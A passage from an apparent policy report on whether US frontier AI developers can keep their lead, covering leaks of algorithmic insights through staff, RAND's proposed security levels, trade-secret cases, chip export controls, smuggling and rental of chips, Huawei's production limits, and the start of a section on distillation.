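The more a developer's lead depends on ideas, the more it matters whether the developer can keep them secret. Nobody outside the companies has counted how many ideas have leaked. The evidence consists of experts' judgements about how leaks could happen and a few cases that reached the courts or the news. It suggests that ideas leak mainly through people, but gives little indication of how much a rival gains from them.

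### Why ideas are hard to hold

In May 2025 RAND held a workshop in San Francisco on protecting algorithmic insights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the resulting study in July 2026. Twenty experts in AI research, AI safety, hardware and security took part, ten in person and ten in their own time. They judged which methods of attack five classes of attacker could feasibly use, from amateurs to the best intelligence agencies, and how well defences would work. The researchers turned these ratings into "gap scores", which compare the attacker's ability with the strength of the defence, and used them to adjust a set of security levels. They also interviewed participants and searched the literature for real incidents.

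Small insights are harder to protect, because one person can memorise a short trick but not a whole training system. Protection is also harder when many employees need the insight for their work. A recipe often exists in several places, and a thief needs to reach only one of them. Some insights are also visible from outside the company. Anyone who used the first reasoning models could see the basic idea, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the finished model.

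Two other properties affect what an insight is worth to a thief. Transferability is how well it works in other models and on other hardware. Shelf life, which may be weeks or years, is how long it stays valuable until something better replaces it or someone else discovers it.

The experts worried most about people. An employee may say too much at a conference or a party, move to a competitor, or cooperate with a foreign government. Technical controls alone cannot prevent this. Of the 44 attack methods the study lists, six are specific to insights, and five of those involve former employees, conversation, or someone watching or listening. The experts also thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as badly configured systems, because success depends more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

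Each expert gave a yes-or-no answer for each method, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that most of the experts thought an attack was feasible, not that they thought it easy or common. The scores can help a company decide where to look first, especially where experts from different professions agreed, as they did about insiders, but they are not enough to estimate the probability of a leak. With only 20 experts, small differences between scores mean little. The study also did not try to put a value on stolen insights.

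### What secrecy would cost

RAND's five security levels build on one another, and each is designed to stop a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget for one operation | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 | Basic monitoring of devices and networks |
| 2 | Skilled individual hackers | up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
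| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | up to $1 million | Formal compartments; monitoring for unusual staff behaviour |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in routine operations | up to $10 million | Isolated networks; limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | up to $1 billion | Cleared staff; hardened sites; no remote work |

Companies could adopt the first two levels with little disruption, but staff would begin to notice the third. At level 4, researchers would handle the protected insights on networks cut off from the internet, and no one could open the most sensitive material alone. Researchers could work remotely only from approved locations, and they would have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications for review. Level 4 would also rule out AI coding assistants that run outside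 the company's own systems. A frontier developer could use its own model instead, but a smaller company might not have one good enough.

Level 5 would end remote work on protected insights, and some staff might have to live on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. That may be the most damaging rule for research, because people who improve AI models often need to combine ideas from several areas. Secure sites could take years to build and might need government help. Since an insight may lose its value in months, the sites would mainly protect secrets the company doesn't have yet. Wartime Los Alamos had many similar restrictions, but Klaus Fuchs still passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union while working there.

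The experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered advanced physical protection essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or worth the money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the two sides largely accepted each other's points about the threat and the cost, but disagreed about whether a company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

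### Thefts and lawsuits

The best-documented case of AI secrets being stolen is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he began taking files in 2022, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

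The trade-secret convictions stood. The judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Ding took thousands of pages, which prosecutors described as mainly about Google's infrastructure, meaning its chips and the software that lets its data centres train large models. In 2023 he set up a company in Shanghai. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that, according to the US State Department, he promoted the company's ability to reproduce Google's infrastructure in China, and that a Beijing venture capital firm gave it seed money. In October 2026 the department imposed sanctions on the company and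 four Chinese investment entities.

One employee was able to copy a great deal of confidential material. The verdict does not show whether it helped a rival, because the jury had to decide only whether Ding stole the secrets. The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. To use the chip designs, a Chinese company would also have needed a factory able to make such chips, so hardware denial may have prevented some of the stolen secrets from being used.

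A more recent case is closer to what the RAND experts feared. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly taken weights, source code or customer data. The charge is an allegation, and the complaint contains no explanation of what he meant to do with any recordings.

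Companies have also sued each other, and the results show that the law forbids little of this. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret, and its owner loses legal protection by failing to take reasonable steps to guard it. The owner must also prove that somebody acquired the information by improper means. Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) explains that reverse engineering a product or piecing together public information is not improper.

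Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI after eight xAI employees left for OpenAI at about the same time. The judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). In June she dismissed an amended version and did not allow xAI another attempt. She reasoned that asking a new employee about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

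An employee who takes files can still be sued personally. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) describes a separate suit in which xAI alleged that one of its first engineers had admitted in writing to stealing secrets to take to OpenAI. According to the complaint, he had sold about $7 million of xAI shares three days before he resigned. A company has a much better chance of proving that someone copied a file than that someone passed on what they remembered.

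### Researchers who change employers

Much know-how moves legally, when employees change jobs. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. About 85 per cent of the leading American developers' job postings are in San Francisco (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026, *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*), so many researchers can change employers without leaving the city or losing touch with former colleagues.

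One of the few public figures for such moves concerns Apple, which sued OpenAI in July 2026 in a dispute over devices rather than AI models. OpenAI says that 400 Apple employees have joined it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that in August Apple said it had reason to believe at least 11 more of them had kept or used its information. OpenAI countersued in November, alleging that Apple had learned confidential plans by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI. These are allegations, and Apple's cover only a small minority of the people who moved, though the others presumably also remembered things from their work at Apple.

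Competition for researchers has pushed pay very high. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. High pay doesn't prove that a company is buying secrets, since it might pay as much for talent alone.

Some researchers also move to China. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in early 2025 to lead research on its AI models, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent later that year. Successful nuclear programmes likewise got many of their skills from people who had trained abroad and come home. But those people had usually learned in civilian laboratories, whereas an AI researcher can come straight from a leading developer.

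### Is there much to steal?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI companies' algorithmic secrets deserve as much protection as the blueprints of a bomber or a nuclear submarine. He reasoned that better algorithms contribute about as much to AI progress as more compute does. Because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods, he expected new advances to build up inside them. In his view, keeping these secrets would put American developers years ahead, with an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he thought export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' compute costs by perhaps a factor of three.

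Thousands of people had access to AI companies' most important secrets, and Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. But he thought better security was possible, because probably only dozens of people at a company need the important details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their methods secret even though an employee could give away the essentials in an hour's conversation. Their secrets are easier to keep, however, because the firms don't have to sell access to a product that reveals what the method can do.

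Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has published a very different estimate. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck doubts that AI companies have "that much secret sauce". He guesses that taking a job at a frontier company would be as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the company employees he asked gave a similar median answer. His main argument is that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. He concedes that distillation complicates this, because it can bring a model closer to the frontier than its developer's algorithms alone would.

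If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the earlier illustrative model, Aschenbrenner's factor of 10 to 100 equals roughly one to two years of progress, compared with Buck's 2.5 months. The estimates differ partly because Buck asked what would help someone trying to make AI safe, and training settings that don't matter for safety could matter a lot to a competitor. He also hears much of the industry's gossip, so he has less left to learn than a developer in Beijing might.

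Aschenbrenner expects the gap between American and Chinese models to grow to years if American companies keep their secrets, and to stay small if the secrets leak. Buck's view implies that better security would make little difference for now. The measured lags of three to ten months fit both views, since followers might be close because secrets leaked or because there were few secrets to leak. If a leading company greatly tightened its security and its lead then grew without a matching increase in its compute, Aschenbrenner would probably be right.

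The history of particular ideas provides a little evidence about leaks. Aschenbrenner thought that developers would run short of training text, that the next breakthrough would come from methods such as reinforcement learning and artificial data, and that China would get stuck without that breakthrough. Reasoning models were such an advance, and DeepSeek had one within months of OpenAI's o1, well within the period he gave. But there is no public evidence that anyone stole the method, and DeepSeek may have developed it independently.

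Buck gives two other examples. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the better rule for balancing model size and data before Google's DeepMind published it in 2022. They may have found it independently, or it may have leaked between companies, but either way no single company kept it secret for long. OpenAI also kept its work on reasoning quiet for about ten months before it released o1, and Buck has heard that it wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the method. If that is true, companies can misjudge which of their ideas are secret, and they are unlikely to give special protection to an idea they think everybody knows.

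Buck's account seems somewhat more convincing on the public record so far, because developers have often found ideas independently or shown each other what was possible. But it would be risky to rely on it for long, because Buck himself expects insiders' advantage to grow if AI speeds up research, since a company with a secure lead would have less reason to release its best models. Aschenbrenner worries most about the same period, when a rival might steal a model able to do AI research.

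The value of the secrets also determines how much security is worthwhile. Aschenbrenner considers measures that slow research by 10 per cent, which would set a leader back about 1.2 months a year. If secrecy gave the leader a single gain of 2.5 months over its rivals, the slowdown would cancel it in about two years; a one-year gain would last ten years. This assumes that rivals keep advancing at the same rate. If they depend on a steady supply of the leader's ideas, as Aschenbrenner believes, secrecy would slow them too, and its benefits could continue to outweigh the slowdown.

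He also thinks companies might choose too little security, even if more would be worthwhile for the country, because a company that accepts the slowdown alone may lose customers to a less careful American competitor. Government rules that applied to every leading company would remove that disadvantage, though each would still advance more slowly.

### How much of the know-how is tacit

If AI know-how is mostly tacit, a rival gains much more from hiring people than from stealing files. But AI know-how is less likely to be mostly tacit than bomb know-how was, because it can be written as computer code. A drawing of a bomb part leaves out the machinist's skill, while a training program contains every instruction the computer has to follow. A capable developer with suitable chips can run the program, change it and observe the results.

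Most of what followers have had to work out also looks like information that somebody could have written down. Examples include the training data and code that DeepSeek withheld when it released R1, and the mixture of training data, which Buck says developers of open-weight models still keep secret. This information resembles the instruction to wear gloves when assembling centrifuges. Other parts of the work probably require practice, such as keeping a huge cluster of chips running or judging which results from small experiments will hold at a larger scale.

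Job postings offer some evidence about how much practice AI developers think people need. Wu and colleagues found that postings from six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, asked for at least 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 years at the leading American developers. Campus recruitment accounted for nearly 20 per cent of the engineering roles. By contrast, American weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even a physicist with the right background needed about five years to become useful.

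The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Among postings that gave an explicit figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years. China's government also encourages companies to recruit on campus. New graduates may still learn tacit skills from senior colleagues after they arrive, which job postings would not show. But if long experience were essential to most of the work, Chinese developers would find it hard to stay within months of the frontier while hiring so many people without it.

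A leak from an American company could not easily supply some of the skills in the postings. ByteDance wants engineers who can make models run faster on Nvidia chips, but it also favours applicants who have worked with Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend. Z.ai advertises that it trained an image model entirely on domestic chips. Getting good performance from unfamiliar hardware takes a lot of trial and error, and American developers have little reason to learn to do this on Ascend. Chip controls therefore make some stolen know-how harder to transfer, though they also push Chinese companies to build their own expertise.

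Basic competence in AI has spread widely. Wu and colleagues mention that Meituan, a Chinese company best known for delivering food, has built its own reasoning model with 560 billion weights. Nothing comparable happened with nuclear weapons, where even governments with detailed plans needed years and thousands of staff. The lesson that documents transfer little without skilled people is much weaker for AI, because many likely recipients already have skilled people. It probably still holds for a government or company starting from nothing.

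The share of know-how that is tacit may also be shrinking. Researchers often remember which experiments failed, and why, without writing it down. AI agents that write code and run experiments can leave a written record of each attempt, so a company that uses them heavily could end up with most of its practical experience in files. A thief who copied those files could get much of the knowledge that now leaves a company only when a researcher changes jobs.

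## Chip controls in force: delay, evasion and home production

Leaked know-how is of little use to a developer who lacks the chips to apply it. The United States has restricted China's supply of advanced AI chips since October 2022, so there are now four years of evidence about hardware denial in AI. Chinese developers report a shortage, but they have obtained a large amount of restricted compute through smuggling and renting. The controls have been hardest to evade in chip manufacturing, where China lacks the best machines and long experience using them.

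### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued its first broad chip rule on 7 October 2022. The rule restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and computers containing them. It also controlled goods for Chinese plants that make advanced chips, and extended to some foreign products that depend on American technology, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022).

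Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and a year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which complied with the new limits, and sold almost $18 billion worth to China. In December 2024 BIS issued two rules that aimed to impair China's own ability to make advanced chips and added 140 organisations to a list of restricted buyers, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains. The rules also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor.

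Since then the United States has both tightened and loosened its rules. It began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports of the chip. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would approve sales of the H200, which McGuire describes in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* as the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. A month later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Shipments nevertheless stalled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

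Chinese companies still rented the same chips abroad, which was generally legal. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence when a data centre anywhere provides a significant amount of computing from advanced American chips to companies with headquarters in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Officials will decide on applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use. Because of the risk that buyers will send chips on to China, it also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. It formally repeals the January 2025 rule, including that rule's unused controls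 on model weights.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that operate as one are counted together.

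Together, 760 H100s have enough memory to hold about twenty copies of Kimi K3, but training such a model on them would be much harder. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that K3's pre-training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40 per cent of their rated 8-bit speed, the 760 chips would need about 15 months for that run. The rule therefore restricts training a model much more than running one on a modest scale, although a company could rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected data centres for experiments.

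### Signs of delay

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, its usual six-month interval between major models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. The new rule may also further delay Z.ai's next flagship model, which was already late for other reasons.

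A longer interval between releases increases a company's average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as before. Suppose its models come out five months behind the leader, and the leader improves steadily. If the company releases a model every six months, its lag grows to 11 months before the next one appears and averages eight. If it releases one a year, the lag grows to 17 months and averages 11. On these assumptions, the control adds about three months to the leader's average lead, though smaller updates between major releases would reduce that.

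The reported delay is a forecast that assumes a complete loss of access. BIS may grant some licences, and Moonshot may find more chips inside China. But the company has been raising money from investors, so it has little reason to exaggerate its difficulties.

Other Chinese developers have complained of shortages for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to next-generation research. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) contrasts such caution with the popular view that China was about to catch up.

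The companies' use of their chips supports these statements. According to a leaked transcript, Liang told investors in July 2026 that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei processors, which he considered equivalent to 4,000 Nvidia processors. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find this ratio reasonable for running models. For training, they estimate that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips. They also report that DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs.

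About 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre.

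These figures count chips by location, so they miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added rented Western capacity to imports, smuggled chips and domestic production, and reached a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who had not seen that figure worked backwards from China's AI workloads and got 2.8 million. This second ChinaTalk estimate relies on a good deal of guesswork, and the colleague acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that happen to match, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If the estimates are roughly right, all of China has little more than one and a half times the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

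### Smuggled and rented chips

According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had moved the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s (90 per cent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025. The central figure is about a third of the AI compute in China at the time, and three times the compute in all the H20s Nvidia had sold there legally.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and journalists alleged had gone missing from legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine tenths of them from two large cases. It then guessed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and arrived at a total of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each seemed to sell, and gave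 700,000.

The two results partly support each other, but they share some sources and may count some of the same chips. Many of the allegations had not been proved in court. The market method is also partly based on a model by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) had estimated the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, or about 10 per cent of the computing capacity for training that China acquired that year, with a range from 1 to 40 per cent.

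Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with large-scale smuggling. Trading partners' statistics often differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six.

Smuggled chips matter a lot to China but do little to narrow the gap. The central estimate is that they supply about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, roughly what xAI owned at the time. One company with all of them could have competed near the frontier, but reporters found many sellers handling a few hundred chips at a time, and a developer cannot easily combine scattered lots into one large training cluster.

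Smugglers also have to move more computing power every year to keep their share of the market. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Smuggling grew faster than that between 2024 and 2025, when the estimated annual amount tripled, but American prosecutors have since disrupted several of the largest operations.

Renting chips was easier than smuggling them, and harder to measure. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available for anyone to rent, so Chinese customers could have rented large amounts of computing power without being noticed. Many American politicians saw this as the main gap in the controls, and the House of Representatives had already passed a bill to close it (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration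 moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The November rule may reduce renting faster than police work reduces smuggling, because a data-centre operator with a contract, an address and a need for more Nvidia chips has much to lose by breaking it.

### A requirement that keeps rising

Kemp found that controls on basic centrifuges gradually stopped working because the machine stayed the same while more countries became able to build it. China's chip industry has improved as well. Huawei's best AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100. If the H100 were a fixed standard, as the old centrifuge was, China would be close to meeting it.

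But Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022. Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, compares what the two companies can make now:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips made or sold in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips expected in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Expected 2026 output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak 4-bit speed of a leading 2026 chip (thousand trillion operations a second) | 2 | 13.5 |
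| Transistors per square millimetre in the best available process | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei will nearly double the number of chips it makes but still produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Some of this gap comes from lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells and which China cannot buy. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer on which Huawei relies, uses older machines that print each fine layer in several passes. This is slower and more expensive, and more can go wrong. SMIC will keep improving, but so will TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep fitting about twice as many transistors into the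 same area. Huawei plans to compensate by putting more silicon into each chip and connecting more chips.

Memory is the tighter limit at present. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures give Nvidia a lead of about 100 times, so if Huawei used only Chinese memory, it would produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Even if it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

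The latest news fits this account. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing small quantities of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November. In December, Huawei asked prospective buyers of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own HBM, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei is also developing its own memory, which its researchers will present in February.

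The price of the Ascend 950DT also rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000, and the B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit arithmetic.

Forecasts to 2028 and 2030 depend on company plans and guesses about factory output, and a surprise in Chinese memory production would change them substantially. The evidence for 2026 is firmer. So far, the rising requirement has kept chip controls effective, unlike the controls on basic centrifuges.

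The result is different for a developer with a fixed target. In 2026 Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 Chinese processors. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the training took about 10²⁵ operations. They infer from Meituan's description of the chips' memory that the processors were probably an older Huawei type. LongCat 2.0 performs about as well as the small, cheap models of leading American companies. The same analysts calculate that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model on the scale of Kimi K3 in about 49 days, compared with five days for the same number of GB300s. China can therefore already train a useful large model on its own processors, as Kemp's account would predict for any fixed standard.

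Those processors may contain foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a dismantled Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, which had a processor from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in large amounts of both. LongCat is good evidence that Chinese engineers can run a huge cluster of Huawei-class chips, but weaker evidence that Chinese factories can make the chips for one without foreign parts.

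### Skill in the factory

An advanced chip goes through many hundreds of manufacturing steps, and a fault in almost any of them can ruin it. The share of chips that work is called the yield. Suppose there are 1,000 steps and faults occur independently. A factory that gets each step right 99.96 per cent of the time has a yield of about 67 per cent. At 99.86 per cent, the yield falls to about 25 per cent.

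CXMT's yield for HBM3E is 20 to 30 per cent, while the South Korean company SK hynix achieves roughly 70 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026). CXMT therefore has to process more than twice as much silicon as SK hynix for each working stack. It is going ahead anyway because memory is so scarce in China (Hess, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, 2026).

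Size matters as well. If defects land at random, with D of them per unit of area, a chip of area A escapes them all with probability:

e^(−D × A)

At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 per cent of 665-square-millimetre chips would work, compared with 45 per cent of 400-square-millimetre chips. Huawei shrank its processor dies by about this amount between the 910C and the 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made them smaller because SMIC's process produces more defects than TSMC's.

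Engineers raise yields by repeatedly making chips, measuring them, tracing the faults and adjusting the machines. Much of what they learn applies to one process in one factory, and they cannot always explain it. Intel, for example, long followed a policy called Copy Exactly, under which new factories reproduced the original factory's equipment and settings down to small details because nobody could be sure which details mattered.

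Some of this skill is also built into the machines, as in Dennis's examples, but not everyone can buy them. A handful of companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make much of the most advanced chipmaking equipment, and their governments can stop them from selling it. A factory without an EUV machine lacks both the skill built into it and the chance to practise with it. Controls on chipmaking equipment are therefore largely a way of denying manufacturing know-how, even though the rules mostly list hardware.

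The 2022 rule also required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some American equipment makers soon withdrew their staff from Chinese plants. But skilled people of other nationalities can still go to work there. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. Like the Germans who helped Iraq with centrifuges, such engineers may save China years, but Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines to be ready for production before 2030.

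It is unclear how much of CXMT's low yield comes from inexperience and how much from inferior machines. SK hynix has made HBM for more than a decade, so a beginner would do worse even with identical equipment. If inexperience is the main cause, CXMT's yield should climb over the next year or two. If it levels off well below 70 per cent, the equipment controls are probably responsible.

### Do controls speed up home production?

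Critics of the controls argue that they have given Huawei a protected market. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90 per cent of China's AI chip market, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and Chinese developers had little reason to use a weaker product. Huawei now expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Developers who use Huawei's chips also find faults and improve the software, which makes the chips more attractive to other customers.

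Chinese manufacturers have expanded too. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all its capacity for Ascend processors, it could make tens of millions a year. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that the controls may increasingly affect how Chinese companies design models and clusters, rather than whether they can build them.

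McGuire replies that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the United States should keep the controls. The memory shortage supports this. A protected market gives Huawei more orders, but Huawei cannot fill them without HBM, even with tens of millions of processor dies. The chip controls raise demand for Chinese products, while the controls on memory and machinery limit supply. A policy that restricted only finished chips would be much more open to the critics' objection.

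China would keep building its own chip industry even if the controls ended. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* points out that the country's domestic chip programme was under way years before the AI boom. When the United States allowed the H20 again, Beijing restricted it. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, lists the government's push for self-reliance among the reasons for the Chinese companies' growing market share.

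The controls may still have made that push stronger and more urgent. Chinese leaders could hardly have asked developers to give up better chips if supply from Nvidia had been secure. Present evidence suggests that the controls reduce China's compute until about 2030. They may increase its ability to make chips after that, but nobody yet has the data to estimate by how much. A government that expects the next few years of AI to matter most will find this trade-off more attractive than one that expects a long contest.

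Selling China the H200 while withholding EUV machines would follow the Bucy report's advice to lift controls on most products but restrict the means of making them. But AI chips are also tools for finding new methods, so selling them gives China some of what it needs to find those methods itself.

### Which effects come from the controls

Chinese developers would probably have less compute than their American rivals even in an open market, because they have less money. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. The controls cause part of this gap, since a company short of chips can serve fewer customers, but they are unlikely to cause all of it.

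Beijing's own limits on the H20 reduced supply in 2025, so American policy did not cause all of the shortage since then. HBM has been expensive outside China as well. Huawei's chips are slower in practice than on paper because its software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and the controls did not cause that gap. American developers tightened their measures against distillation in the same months that the chip rules tightened, and those measures caused some of the delay at Z.ai.

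The measured lags do not show whether the controls have worked, either. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with no clear trend. That might mean the controls have done little, or that Chinese developers would have caught up without them. The first controls took effect weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so there is hardly any earlier record of how the two countries' language models compared. Large legal sales of the H20, smuggling and chip rental also weakened the controls for most of the period.

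The November rule offers a better test, because it removes one source of compute on a known date. On its usual schedule, Moonshot would release its next major model in about January 2027, before the deadline for existing data centres to obtain licences, and the one after that in July. If the July model arrives much later, while developers with their own chips inside China keep to their schedules, the loss of rented compute will be the most likely reason.

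## Distillation: copying from a product on sale

In distillation, a rival collects enough answers from a developer's model to train its own model to give similar ones. Frontier developers sell these answers to anyone with an account, whereas no nuclear power ever let its rivals question its bomb designers. The rival doesn't need a spy, a recruit or a copy of the weights. Distillation also differs from anything in the history of nuclear weapons because the rival doesn't learn how the seller built the model.

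### From answers to a trained copy

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The rival writes questions about a skill it wants, such as repairing faulty code, and collects the teacher's answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It checks the answers, for instance by running the code, and throws out the bad ones. Then it trains the student to give the remaining answers to the same questions.

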